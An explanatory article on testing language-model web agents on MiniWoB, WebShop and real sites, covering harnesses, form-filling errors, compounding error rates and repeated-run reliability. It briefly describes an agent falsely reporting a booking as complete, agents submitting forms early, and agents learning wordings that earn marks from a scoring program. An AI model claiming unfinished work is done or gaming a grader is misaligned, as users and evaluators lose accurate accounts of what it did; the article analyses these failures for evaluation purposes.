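# Testing language-model web agents on MiniWoB, WebShop and real websites: form-filling errors and reliability

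## How a web agent fills in a form, and what counts as success

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. People use web agents to fill in forms, book travel and buy things, and several browsers released in 2025, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, have one built in. Two tests for these agents are MiniWoB, a collection of small made-up pages from 2017, and WebShop, a simulated online shop from 2022. In both, a program checks whether the agent carried out the instruction, so scoring takes little effort and is repeatable. It is harder to say whether a high score predicts anything about how an agent will handle a real airline's booking form. This depends partly on how the agent works and partly on what counts as success in the test.

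### Observe, act, observe again

The model chooses actions, and the harness, the software around the model, carries them out in the browser. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". At the start of a run, the harness sends the model the user's instruction and some description of the current page. The model replies with an action or a short batch of actions, such as clicking or typing. The harness carries them out, captures the page in its new state and sends that back to the model, which then picks the next action.

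In OpenAI's version, the loop ends when the model stops requesting actions. In Google's documentation for its own model, the loop can also end because of an error or a safety block, and the harness asks the user to confirm some actions before carrying them out. Researchers usually add a step limit. For BrowserGym, a shared framework for testing web agents, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) suggests at most 10 steps on MiniWoB and 30 or 50 on larger sites. An agent that runs out of steps fails, even if it had almost finished. An agent that ends the run itself makes a completion claim, which is a signal, possibly false, that the task is finished.

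A harness can describe a page in several ways. The fullest is the DOM, the tree of elements (fields, buttons, text) that a browser builds from the page's code. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues put the raw DOM of some pages at more than a million tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model reads. The accessibility tree is a smaller version of the DOM. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark built on copies of websites, describes it as the subset of elements that matter for displaying the content, each with its role (such as a link), text and properties. It can still exceed 100,000 tokens. A screenshot shows things that both trees leave out, such as a menu covering a button. Some harnesses draw numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can refer to a box by its number.

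Giving an agent a screenshot as well as the DOM can matter a good deal. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same 934 tasks with and without screenshots. Gemini 3 Pro got 75.9% of the tasks right with both and 59.2% with the DOM alone. The gap was about six points on the easiest level and 23 on the hardest. Some of this is by design, since WebForge makes tasks harder partly by increasing their visual complexity. An agent filling in a plain form with labelled text boxes would presumably lose less accuracy without the screenshot.

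Similarly, the model can specify where to act on the page in two ways. It can name an element by the number that the harness has given it, and the harness then locates the element. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, the harness does this by looking up the element's position on the page. The model can also give screen coordinates, for example a click at x=121, y=197. Coordinates work on anything visible, including custom controls that have no usable label, but a click that lands a few pixels off hits something else. Either way, the model has few kinds of action to choose from. The actions that OpenAI's tool can request are click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. There is no action for choosing a date, so if a page has a date picker (a control that opens a calendar), the agent has to find the right month and day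 by clicking.

Parts of the page can also block a click. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show an agent trying to click Google's search button while the menu of suggested searches covers it. The click fails, and the harness passes the error message back with the next view of the page, so the model can close the menu and try again. The click raises an error because the agent named the button as its target. A click by coordinates at the same spot would have landed on one of the suggestions and raised no error.

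### How much of the score belongs to the harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness supplies observations, decides what goes into the model's prompt, runs the loop, executes actions, stores the state of the task, and checks results. The survey reports that Gemini 3 Pro scores 51.2% on WebArena in BrowserGym's general-purpose harness and 71.6% in a specialised one called OpAgent. These figures come from separate reports with different prompts, retry rules and search budgets, so they compare two whole systems and don't show how much of the 20-point gap is due to the harness.

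A more careful study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), compares the same models in different harnesses and across identical reruns, because scores vary somewhat even when nothing changes. No harness leads consistently, and a harness that helps one model can hurt another. The agents had no access to the web, so the experiment doesn't test how a harness presents a page, which is the part that matters most for forms. Still, a claim that a model "scores 70% on web tasks" is incomplete unless it also names the harness.

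### One flight form, four errors

An invented airline's form, used here as an example, has four controls: From, To, date and number of passengers. From and To are autocomplete fields, text boxes that suggest matching entries as the user types and accept only an entry from the list. A Search button is below the controls, and a Book button comes after the search results. The agent's instruction is to book a flight for two people from London Gatwick to San José, Costa Rica, on 3 April.

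The agent might put a value in the wrong field. For example, if the user wants to fly from Gatwick to San José, the agent might type San José into From and Gatwick into To, and the site would return a valid list of flights in the wrong direction.

The agent might choose the wrong airport code from a list, for example by clicking SJC (San Jose, California) instead of SJO (San José, Costa Rica).

It might enter the wrong date. It types 03/04, the site puts the month first, and the form now holds 4 March.

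Or it might fill in everything correctly and press Book, the final action that commits the task, but never check whether the booking went through. The page reloads and shows a request in red for the second passenger's date of birth, yet the agent reports that it has booked the flight. This run is an overclaim because the agent signals completion when no ticket has been issued.

Forms check mainly for blanks and impossible values. San Jose, California, has an airport and 4 March is a real date, so a site can confirm a booking that contains any of the first three errors.

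The usual measure, success rate, is the share of attempts in which the agent meets every requirement of the task. An attempt with three correct fields out of four counts as a failure, though WebShop also reports a score with partial credit. The strict measure suits bookings, where a wrong destination can make a ticket useless. However, an agent can fill in individual fields with high accuracy and still have a much lower success rate.

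### Small error rates over many fields

If an agent gets each field right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, it gets all N fields right with probability pᴺ. At 98% accuracy per field, it fills in a 10-field form without error about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a 20-field form about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The same calculation applies to the steps of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

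The 82% estimate for ten fields assumes that errors are independent, which is false in general. With average accuracy fixed at 98% per field, the share of perfect forms depends on how the errors are distributed. If they all fall in the same few forms, because an agent that misreads the request gets every field wrong, then 98% of forms are perfect. If no two errors fall in the same form, ten fields with a 2% error rate each spoil 20% of forms, and 80% are perfect. The true figure for ten fields therefore lies between 80% and 98%, so the 82% estimate is near the bottom of the range and can be far too low when errors cluster. For twenty fields, the range is 60% to 98%.

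*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, which the agents carried out through direct requests to a server rather than on a web page. If success on each subtask were independent, the single-subtask scores would predict that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains succeed, but 74.4% did. The paper suggests that a model able to handle the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later parts too, and that the grader skips some intermediate checks in a chain that it applies when subtasks are tested individually. It does not separate the two effects. If skipped checks explain the gap, the higher success rate is no reason to expect better results on a flight form, where every field counts.

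There is also evidence that one error leads to more. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may not have caused the later ones, because hard tasks make both more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes independent errors as only a useful null model. It sketches an alternative in which most runs go well and some go badly wrong.

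The formula also leaves out correction. A wrong date does no harm if it is fixed before someone presses Book. Wang and colleagues use a toy model to show the value of correction. Each step introduces an error with probability 3%, and an uncorrected error becomes a permanent failure with probability 5% per step. Without corrections, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If the agent repairs an existing error with probability 25% per step, about 60% do. The parameters are made up, but the result suggests that rereading the form before the final click could improve reliability more than using a slightly better model.

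### Once, usually, or every time

"Can the agent book a flight?" has at least three meanings. It can mean whether the agent ever succeeds (capability), how often it succeeds on average (success rate), or how consistently it succeeds when it attempts the same task several times (repeated-run reliability). In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a 99.97% chance of at least one success in five, but only about a 33% chance of five in a row (0.8⁵). The 33% figure is the useful one for judging an agent that makes a monthly booking unsupervised.

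This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and that every task is equally hard for the agent. Consider two agents that each average 80% over ten tasks. One always succeeds on the same eight tasks and always fails on the other two, so its pass^5 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance of succeeding on any task at each attempt, so its pass^5 is 33%. The first is much easier to use, since its user can learn which two tasks to do by hand. Because the overall success rate alone doesn't distinguish these agents, Yao and colleagues run each task several times, compute pass^k for each task separately, and then average the results.

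Models vary in how consistently they complete the same task. Across the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the share of tasks completed in at least one of five attempts ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share completed in all five ranged from 42% to 86%. The strongest models tended to fail on the same tasks each time. Their average success rates were in the high eighties and fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five attempts had to succeed. If they had had an 88% chance of success on every attempt at every task, their rates would have fallen to about 53%.

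Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times each on research questions and a checked subset of τ-bench, and found that models able to solve a task, including recent ones, often failed to do so consistently. The server tasks may have been easier for the best models, leaving less room for luck. Neither study tested browser forms. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone, which applies to forms too.

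Retrying is a reasonable remedy when the task is to look something up, but a poor one for a write task, which submits or changes something. If a ticket booking went through but the confirmation page never loaded, a second attempt buys a second set of tickets. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

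### Three places to test

The easiest place to test an agent is a simulated page, as in MiniWoB and WebShop, where researchers control the content and responses. Every agent faces the same page, a program can read the result, and no real money is spent on a mistaken purchase. Simulated pages are less realistic than live websites, though they can be more elaborate than MiniWoB's. Yuan and colleagues had AI agents generate small websites with pop-ups, cookie notices and artificial delays. In some tasks, the site computes a code from everything the agent has done there, and only the right sequence of changes yields the right code. Generated pages can also be broken. Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed a check that they were solvable.

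Self-hosted copies are closer to real websites. WebArena's tasks run on working replicas of a shop, a forum and a software-development site, among others, and a program checks the state of the site afterwards. A changed profile or a stray order stays in the database, so researchers have to restore the copy before the next agent starts. Tasks can also interfere with each other within a run, which limits WebArena to between two and four tasks at a time in BrowserGym. Yuan and colleagues point out that the copies lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of the public web, and argue that scores on them therefore overstate how robust an agent is.

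Live sites, meaning real public websites, have all of that clutter, along with defences that may block automated visitors. They can also change their layout without notice or show different content in another country, so two agents tested a month apart may not have faced the same task. Yuan and colleagues report that nearly half the original tasks in Mind2Web, a collection drawn from 137 real websites, were out of date within two years. Write tasks add a further difficulty because researchers cannot reset a live site after each test. A test booking on an airline's site is a real booking, so they must either pay for it or stop before the final button.

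## Scores on small synthetic pages: MiniWoB and MiniWoB++

MiniWoB (Mini World of Bits) is one of the oldest and simplest tests that use simulated pages. It comes from *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a project to train agents to do web tasks with keyboard and mouse. The researchers needed tasks that stayed the same even as the web changed. For one part of the project, crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to find the answers on real websites. The researchers saved the traffic between browser and site so that agents could practise on an offline copy. MiniWoB is a simpler part of the project, a set of tiny made-up pages with one task each.

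The 2017 paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI reused the paper's name in World of Bits 2, the code name for the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent.

### A tiny page and one reward

A MiniWoB page measures 160 by 210 pixels, roughly four by five and a half centimetres on an ordinary monitor. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) report that most pages have between 10 and 50 elements. Each page comes with a written instruction. A program picks the details at random, so the user name in the login task changes from one attempt to the next. The random choices depend on a number called a seed, so researchers can give two agents identical pages by using the same seeds.

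In one of the easiest tasks, the page has two buttons and the agent is told to click button ONE. Harder tasks involve ticking several checkboxes, logging in, picking a date from a calendar, forwarding an email or booking a flight. Many tasks don't involve forms. The *Environments List* from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the benchmark, includes dragging a cube to show one face, playing tic-tac-toe and finding the line that bisects an angle.

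The agent gets no reward until the attempt ends. Under the original rules, which the Farama Foundation keeps as the default, the final reward is between −1 and 1. A positive reward shrinks the longer the agent takes, and some tasks give partial reward for a partly correct answer. In the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, clicking the right button after two seconds earns about 0.8.

Most published work uses a simpler scoring rule, with +1 for success and −1 for anything else. The success rate is then s = (r + 1)/2, where r is the average reward, so an average reward of 0.4 means that 70% of attempts succeeded. The choice of rule matters particularly for language models, because a model that takes several seconds over each click would score badly under the timed rules even if it made no mistakes.

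Liu and colleagues extended the benchmark in 2018 and named the additions MiniWoB++. Some of the new tasks are longer, with up to 12 boxes to tick instead of six. Others replace the labels in the instruction with synonyms, shuffle the order of a form's fields or change the layout between attempts. Researchers now mostly use "MiniWoB++" to mean the old and new tasks together.

### Booking a flight on a MiniWoB page

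The MiniWoB task most like a real airline's booking form is book-flight. One sample instruction on the Farama Foundation's *book-flight* page is to book the cheapest one-way flight from HIB to SWD on 25 October 2016, and another is to book the shortest from Cincinnati, Ohio, to LEX on 16 October. Each instruction gives the origin, the destination, the date, and whether to choose the cheapest or the shortest flight. Places appear as airport codes or city names, and dates always have the month first.

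An agent can also receive the instruction as a list of labelled values. In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Rueckert and colleagues, 2019), one such list gives "from" as WTK, "to" as LON and "date" as 10/21/2016. This version is easier because the agent doesn't have to work out from a sentence which place is the origin.

*Synapse* (2023), a paper on prompting agents with past examples, reprints some of the page's code. The page has two autocomplete fields for the airports, a date field, and an empty results area that is hidden at first. The date field is read-only, so the agent can't type a date and has to open the calendar, find the right month and click the day.

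To carry out Gur and colleagues' example, an agent enters WTK as the origin and LON as the destination, picks 21 October in the calendar and submits the form. It can fill in the three fields in any order, but the form doesn't go through until all three have a value. The page then changes to a list of flights, and the agent books the cheapest (or the shortest, if the instruction asks for that). A program compares the final state of the page with the goal, but the agent can't tell from the reward which value was wrong.

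Gur and colleagues put the number of possible instructions at more than 14 million, with about 100 elements on the page and more than 1,700 different words. This fits the form, since 700 possible origins, 699 destinations and 30 days give about 14.7 million combinations. The number is an obstacle for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it will never see most of the instructions. It matters much less for a language model. A model that can match WTK in the instruction to WTK in a list can probably do the same for the other airports, and all 14 million instructions lead to the same page.

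### Trial and error, 2018–2019

The first agents to do well on MiniWoB were small neural networks, not language models. Researchers trained them for these tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. Forms are hard to learn this way because random clicking almost never completes one, so the agent rarely earns a reward to learn from.

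Shi and colleagues got around this by having their agent imitate about 200 human demonstrations per task before it practised on its own. Liu and colleagues needed only 3 to 10. They turned each one into loose plans, such as "click an email, click Forward, type in a text box, click Send". The agent explored only actions that fitted such a plan, rather than copying the demonstration, and they used its successful attempts to train a more capable network.

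They tested this on 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, the ones an agent can do by clicking on elements and typing words taken from the instruction. This left out tasks such as solving algebra problems. Their agent beat the 2017 one on 38 of the 40.

Liu and colleagues also describe two failures of a comparison agent, which had the same network but learned by imitation followed by practice. It tended to press Submit before ticking all the required boxes, and it sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. They suggest that it submitted early because every demonstration includes the click on Submit, while the boxes to tick vary. On the task with 5 to 12 boxes, the comparison agent never succeeded, whereas the agent with loose plans succeeded 84% of the time. On a form with shuffled fields, the comparison agent succeeded 5% of the time and the agent with loose plans 100%.

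Gur and colleagues used no human demonstrations, and some of their agents learned to press Submit as their first action, an even more extreme form of early submission. They gave −1 for failure and subtracted 0.1 per step to encourage short solutions, so an agent that submitted immediately and failed scored −1.1, while one that failed after ten actions scored −2. Without the step penalty, agents still either submitted at once or clicked at random until they ran out of steps.

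Rewarding each correct field during training, combined with a simple measure of how well the words in the instruction matched the words on the page, raised the success rate to 100%. However, this was on a simplified copy of the flight task, with one month in the calendar and no list of flights to choose from. The agent learned to fill in three fields, which is much less than booking the cheapest flight.

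### The Alaska Airlines form

Liu and colleagues also tested their agent on a copy of the flight search page from Alaska Airlines' mobile site, which they ran in the MiniWoB software at 375 by 667 pixels. A small program replaced the airline's server, and the date was always 1 March 2017. The page has more than 200 elements, including autocomplete fields and date pickers, and a typical attempt takes at least 11 actions. They estimated that an agent acting at random has less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any positive reward.

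In the first version of the task, the agent had to enter two airports and two dates. It earned an average reward of 0.97 after a single demonstration, while the best result of Shi and colleagues was 0.57 with around 80 demonstrations. A harder version has seven fields, adding the ticket type, number of passengers and seat class. The average reward on that version was 0.86 after ten demonstrations.

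These rewards include partial credit and penalties, so they aren't success rates. According to the Farama Foundation's *flight.Alaska-auto* page, an agent that fills in all the required fields earns the fraction that are correct, and one that leaves a required field empty gets −1. An average of 0.86 could therefore describe two agents that differ greatly in how useful they are for buying a ticket. One gets exactly one of seven fields wrong on nearly every form (6/7 is 0.857). The other fills in 93% of forms perfectly and leaves the other 7% incomplete (0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86).

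The test does not fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their method can handle long tasks on real-world websites. Unlike the rest of MiniWoB, the form had the layout and controls of a real site, but it had no live server, and the task ended with a search rather than a purchase.

### Language models on the same pages

A language model has already learned from its training text what a Submit button does, so it can attempt a MiniWoB task with no examples (zero-shot) or with a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot).

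RCI (Recursively Criticize and Improve), from March 2023, was one of the first prompting methods to do well. The model proposes an answer, is prompted to find problems with it, and then writes a better one. RCI used a handful of demonstrations per task, whereas earlier agents had used tens of thousands. *BAGEL* (2024), which compares several agents task by task, lists RCI with GPT-4 at 100% on a search task and 98% on the email inbox, but at only 58% on a page with a single autocomplete field. It has no RCI figures for flight booking or the date picker. Self-criticism can presumably fix a plan that skips a step, but it is less likely to correct a factual error, such as placing SJC in Costa Rica, because the same model checks the answer.

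Also in 2023, *The Unsolved Challenges of LLMs in Open-Ended Web Tasks* used MiniWoB to compare ways of building a zero-shot agent. Agents that acted by writing code did best, and models with openly available weights were competitive with proprietary ones. Describing the page by its accessibility tree instead of its full code reduced accuracy somewhat but was cheaper, especially on larger pages. The saving hardly matters on a page with 30 elements, but the full code of some real pages is too long to use, so the best design for MiniWoB isn't necessarily the best one for real websites.

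Results on individual tasks are more informative about forms than averages are. *BAGEL* includes such results for GPT-3.5 without examples and for PaLM 2, a Google model, with demonstrations that the agent produced by exploring the pages itself. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) covers models fine-tuned (trained further) on recorded demonstrations, including HTML-T5, which is designed to read the code of web pages. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) adds a successor, HTML-T5++, and then combines several MiniWoB tasks into sequences.

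| Agent | Preparation | Flight booking | Date picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 0% | 20% |
| PaLM 2 | Demonstrations from its own exploration | 15% | 40% |
| HTML-T5 | 12,000 demonstrations | 0% | 3% |
| Flan-T5 | 347,000 demonstrations | 48% | 8% |
| HTML-T5 | 347,000 demonstrations | 99% | 16% |
| HTML-T5++ | Fine-tuning | 99% | 100% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but large ones are still informative. Trained on 12,000 demonstrations, HTML-T5 clicked a named button 92% of the time but never booked a flight. Trained on 347,000, it almost always booked the flight. Flan-T5, a more general model, booked it about half the time after training on the same 347,000 demonstrations.

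HTML-T5 scored 99% on booking flights but only 16% on picking dates, even though the flight page also has a calendar. On easier versions of the date task, it scored 100% when all the dates were in December and 56% when they were in November or December. If half the dates in the second version were in December and it got all of those right, it got only about 12% of the November dates right. The model may have learned to click a day in the displayed month but not to move to another month. The flight calendar may have been easier because the sample flight instructions have dates in only three months.

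The kind of control also affects the score. The same model scored 100% on enter-date, where the page has a date input, so it had no trouble with dates themselves.

Better prompting can have as large an effect as more training. *SteP* (2023) compares a single prompt for the whole task with a set of smaller ones, including one for filling in text fields and one for choosing dates. Each method had one demonstration of flight booking. The single prompt succeeded on 10% of attempts and the divided version on 90%, or 5 and 45 out of 50. Some of the gain may be due to the number of examples, since the divided version had 21 and the single prompt 7. The divided version's designers had also worked out in advance which subtasks recur in MiniWoB. A date picker on an unfamiliar site may not work the way the date prompt describes.

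Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, trained an agent called WebGUM on both page code and screenshots. They report that it did better than humans on MiniWoB++ overall, and that combining the two inputs brought a 50% gain on flight booking.

In December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues published lower scores than these. They ran six models in BrowserGym's general-purpose harness on 125 tasks, five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate at 69.8%, followed by o1-mini at 67.8%, Llama 3.1 405B at 64.6% and GPT-4o at 63.8%. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini were below 60%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

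The researchers did not train these general models on MiniWoB demonstrations, and they tested them without screenshots on more than twice as many tasks as the fine-tuned models attempted. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of scores whether agents got better or worse. All six models are two years old, and current ones would very probably score higher. An average attempt with Claude took 3.7 steps and cost less than four cents.

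### The tasks behind the headline number

Success rates on MiniWoB can cover quite different sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues used 40 tasks for their main comparison, and the results for HTML-T5 and HTML-T5++ cover 56. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) uses 43, after removing tasks that require seeing the page, such as counting shapes, and tasks for which its agent lacked suitable actions, including entering a date and entering a time. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of planning, but the resulting average does not measure how well the agent fills in date and time fields, which appear on almost every booking form.

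Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues kept tasks that others had dropped and withheld screenshots, saying that MiniWoB doesn't require them. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent* says some tasks do, naming one that involves counting shapes and another that involves finding a point on a grid. If that is right, part of the 30% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong is due to the missing screenshots and might have nothing to do with forms.

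The set of 125 tasks also contains near-duplicates. The Farama Foundation's list has 77 original tasks, 6 copies without animation delays, 12 additions from MiniWoB++, 12 easier versions for debugging, and 18 tasks that were originally a hidden test set. These add up to 125, so they are almost certainly the tasks in BrowserGym. Counting the easier versions, flight booking is on the list twice and the calendar task four times. An agent that never booked a flight or picked a date from the calendar would fail all six, but would still score 95% if it succeeded at everything else.

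Five attempts per task give a fairly precise average over 125 tasks, but only a rough estimate for any one task. An agent that books flights correctly 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding on all five attempts. With 50 attempts, as in *SteP*, an agent needs a true success rate of about 94% to have the same chance of a perfect record.

MiniWoB is still in use, and the rules continue to vary. EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, includes the 125 tasks and runs each one once by default. Unlike the 2024 comparison, it requires a model that can read images. It also counts any positive reward as a success, so a half-correct answer on a task with partial credit would pass unless the underlying software has turned partial credit off. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which covers another current toolkit, rates the flight task "Very Hard" and the full calendar task "Hard".

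### What a near-perfect score is worth

An agent that reliably completes the flight task can match the parts of an instruction to the right fields, choose from an autocomplete list, operate a calendar and compare a few results. One that fails at these steps on a clean page with three fields is unlikely to manage them on a real page, so low scores are quite informative as long as the harness shows the agent what it needs to see.

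High scores are harder to interpret. If errors were independent and real form fields were as easy as MiniWoB's, a 99% success rate on a task with four pieces of information would imply about 95% on a form with twenty, which is equivalent to five such tasks (0.99⁵). The second assumption is doubtful for several reasons.

The benchmark has few pages. A new seed changes the airports and the date, but the boxes, the calendar and the wording stay much the same. HTML-T5 had trained on this kind of page, so its 99% shows that it had learned this form but not how well it would do on another. General models may have a similar advantage, because the pages have been public for years and could be in their training data. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues raise the same possibility for other benchmarks as one explanation for GPT-4o's improvement between versions.

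The layouts are clean. Even the copied Alaska form has several times as many elements as most MiniWoB pages. MiniWoB++ includes a login page with a random pop-up, but its pages are far less cluttered than a live site. Its login tasks supply the user name and password in the instruction, and the agent never has to fetch a code from a phone or deal with a session that expires halfway through the form.

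The tasks also rarely require waiting. The versions without delays exist because animations interfered with some tasks, and the Farama Foundation excludes five tasks because they require waiting for something to happen. On a real site, the list of matching airports may take a second or two to load, and an agent that presses Enter too soon can leave the field empty or select the wrong entry.

Finally, the only consequence of booking the wrong flight is a reward of −1. The program that checks the result can catch values in the wrong field, wrong airports and wrong dates. It can't test whether an agent would misread 03/04, because every date in the flight task has the month first. It also can't test whether the agent would notice that a booking had failed, because the attempt ends once the agent has booked a flight.

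## Scores in a simulated shop: WebShop

A MiniWoB task usually fits on one small page. WebShop simulates a whole online shop, where an agent has to find a suitable product and buy the right version of it. For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) copied 1.18 million products from Amazon, in fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. They paid crowdworkers to write 12,087 instructions. Each worker saw one product at a time and wrote a request, averaging about 16 words, that should lead a shopping assistant to it.

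WebShop has little to fill in compared with a flight form, because the search box is its only text field and everything else is a button. But picking a size and colour on a product page is much like picking from a drop-down list, so WebShop provides evidence about one common form error, choosing the wrong option from a set of similar ones.

### Four kinds of page and two actions

The shop has a search page, a results page listing ten products, an item page with the price and the options, and item-detail pages with the description or features. The agent has two actions. "Search" submits a text query and works only on the search page. "Choose" presses a button on the current page, such as a product title, a colour or "Back to Search". In a typical run, the agent enters a query, opens a product, selects its options, perhaps reads its description, and then presses "Buy", which ends the episode.

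The agent selects a button by naming it, so it can't miss the button by a few pixels. Yao and colleagues' agents also read each page as simplified text, without the surrounding code, while their human shoppers used an ordinary browser.

The search engine matches words, not meanings, and returns at most 50 products. If an agent pastes in the whole instruction, the product the crowdworker saw is on the first page of results about a third of the time and missing from all five pages more than half the time. Good shoppers therefore rewrite their queries. One person looking for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, first searched in roughly those words. Listings tend to abbreviate dimensions, so the shopper tried "66 x 66 blackout shades" and found a match.

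### How the shop scores a purchase

An agent doesn't have to buy the exact product that the crowdworker saw. A program compares whatever it buys with the request and computes a reward r between 0 and 1:

r = t × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

A is the number of attributes in the request, and a is how many of them the purchased product has. Attributes are short phrases such as "waterproof", which the researchers extracted from product texts and hid from the agent. O is the number of options requested, such as a size or colour, and o is how many of those the agent selected correctly. The price term p is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the denominator is the maximum value of p.

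The type factor t lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two, so without t an agent could earn the full reward for buying the wrong food. The program sets t to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 by comparing the title nouns and Amazon categories of the purchased and target products. The published rule gives 0.5 to products that match on all of these, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the right product could then never earn the full reward.

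One request in the paper is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It has four requirements, which are two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. If the agent buys the right shoe in red, t is 1 and the reward is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. WebShop's task score is the average reward over many purchases, multiplied by 100, so the red shoe counts as 75 in the average. The success rate is the share of purchases with a reward of exactly 1, so the red shoe counts as a failure.

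### The 2022 scores

Yao and colleagues' simplest agent is a fixed rule that searches for the full text of the instruction and buys the first result without choosing any options. On 500 test instructions, its task score, which gives partial credit, was 45.6 out of 100, while its success rate, which counts only completely correct purchases, was 9.6%.

WebShop's best trained agent by task score scored 62.4 and succeeded 28.7% of the time. It used small language models trained first to imitate about 1,000 human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in the shop. Human experts scored 82.1 and succeeded 59.6% of the time. Since every success earns a reward of 1, these figures imply that the trained agent's failed attempts averaged 0.47 and the experts' averaged 0.56.

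Practising in the shop raised the trained agent's task score by 2.5 points but did not improve its success rate, which was 29.1% before. The average length of a run fell from 9.4 pages to 4.8. The agent got better at matching attributes, product type and price, but the share of options it chose correctly fell from 45% to 39%, compared with 74% for the experts. Partial credit presumably encouraged the shorter runs and poorer option choices, because an agent can get most of the score by quickly buying something plausible in the default colour.

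To test whether searching or choosing was harder, the researchers built a program with access to the hidden reward. It tried every product in the search results with every combination of options and bought the combination with the highest reward. It succeeded 85.4% of the time when its query was just the text of the instruction, and 87.8% with the experts' final queries. Choosing was therefore the main problem, at least for agents that searched about as well as this program. Many requests also seem to have several valid answers. The crowdworker's product is absent from the results more than half the time, yet the program failed on only 15% of instructions, so for at least a third of instructions it must have found a different product that earned full marks.

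### Why people failed four times in ten

A 60% success rate is low for people doing ordinary shopping. Yao and colleagues blame impatience for much of the shortfall. Weaker workers tended to search once and buy the first product whose title looked right, even if it didn't come in the requested size or colour. One worker, asked for a stained-glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, bought a lamp after a single search and received a reward of 0.33. The worst worker scored 45.8 and succeeded 10% of the time, almost the same as the fixed rule. The best scored 87.4 and succeeded 69.5% of the time. Workers were paid 70 cents for each completed purchase whatever their score, so they had little reason to keep looking.

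The scoring program also made some scores too low. It matches text, so it gives no credit for a product described as "easy carry" if the hidden attribute is "lightweight". When the researchers rescored 200 human purchases by hand and gave credit for synonyms, the experts' average rose from 81.5 to 89.9, so the program accounted for nearly half of the points they had lost. Average workers gained only 1.4 points, perhaps because more of their purchases really were wrong. Even when scored by hand, the experts got only about two-thirds of the options right.

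Yao and colleagues checked the automatic score by adding marks where the program had missed a synonym, but they didn't look for products that contain the right phrase and still fail to meet the request. The check could therefore hardly have contradicted their conclusion that the score is a reasonably close lower bound on true performance. It does show that the human success rate of 59.6% is probably too low. An agent trained on the same program's scores can learn which wordings earn marks, so one with a success rate above 60% is not necessarily a better shopper than the experts.

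### Language models in the shop

*ReAct* (2022) introduced prompting a language model to write short thoughts between its actions. With one worked example in the prompt and no thoughts, the model scored 62.3 and succeeded 30.1% of the time, about as well as the agents that Yao and colleagues had trained. With thoughts, it scored 66.6 and succeeded 40.0% of the time. The success rate rose by ten points and the task score by only four, which would be expected if the thoughts mostly helped the model meet one last requirement. If ten attempts in a hundred improve from 0.75 to 1, the success rate rises by 10 points and the task score by 2.5. The paper's examples fit this explanation. In one, the model notes before buying an ottoman that it comes in the right size and in blue.

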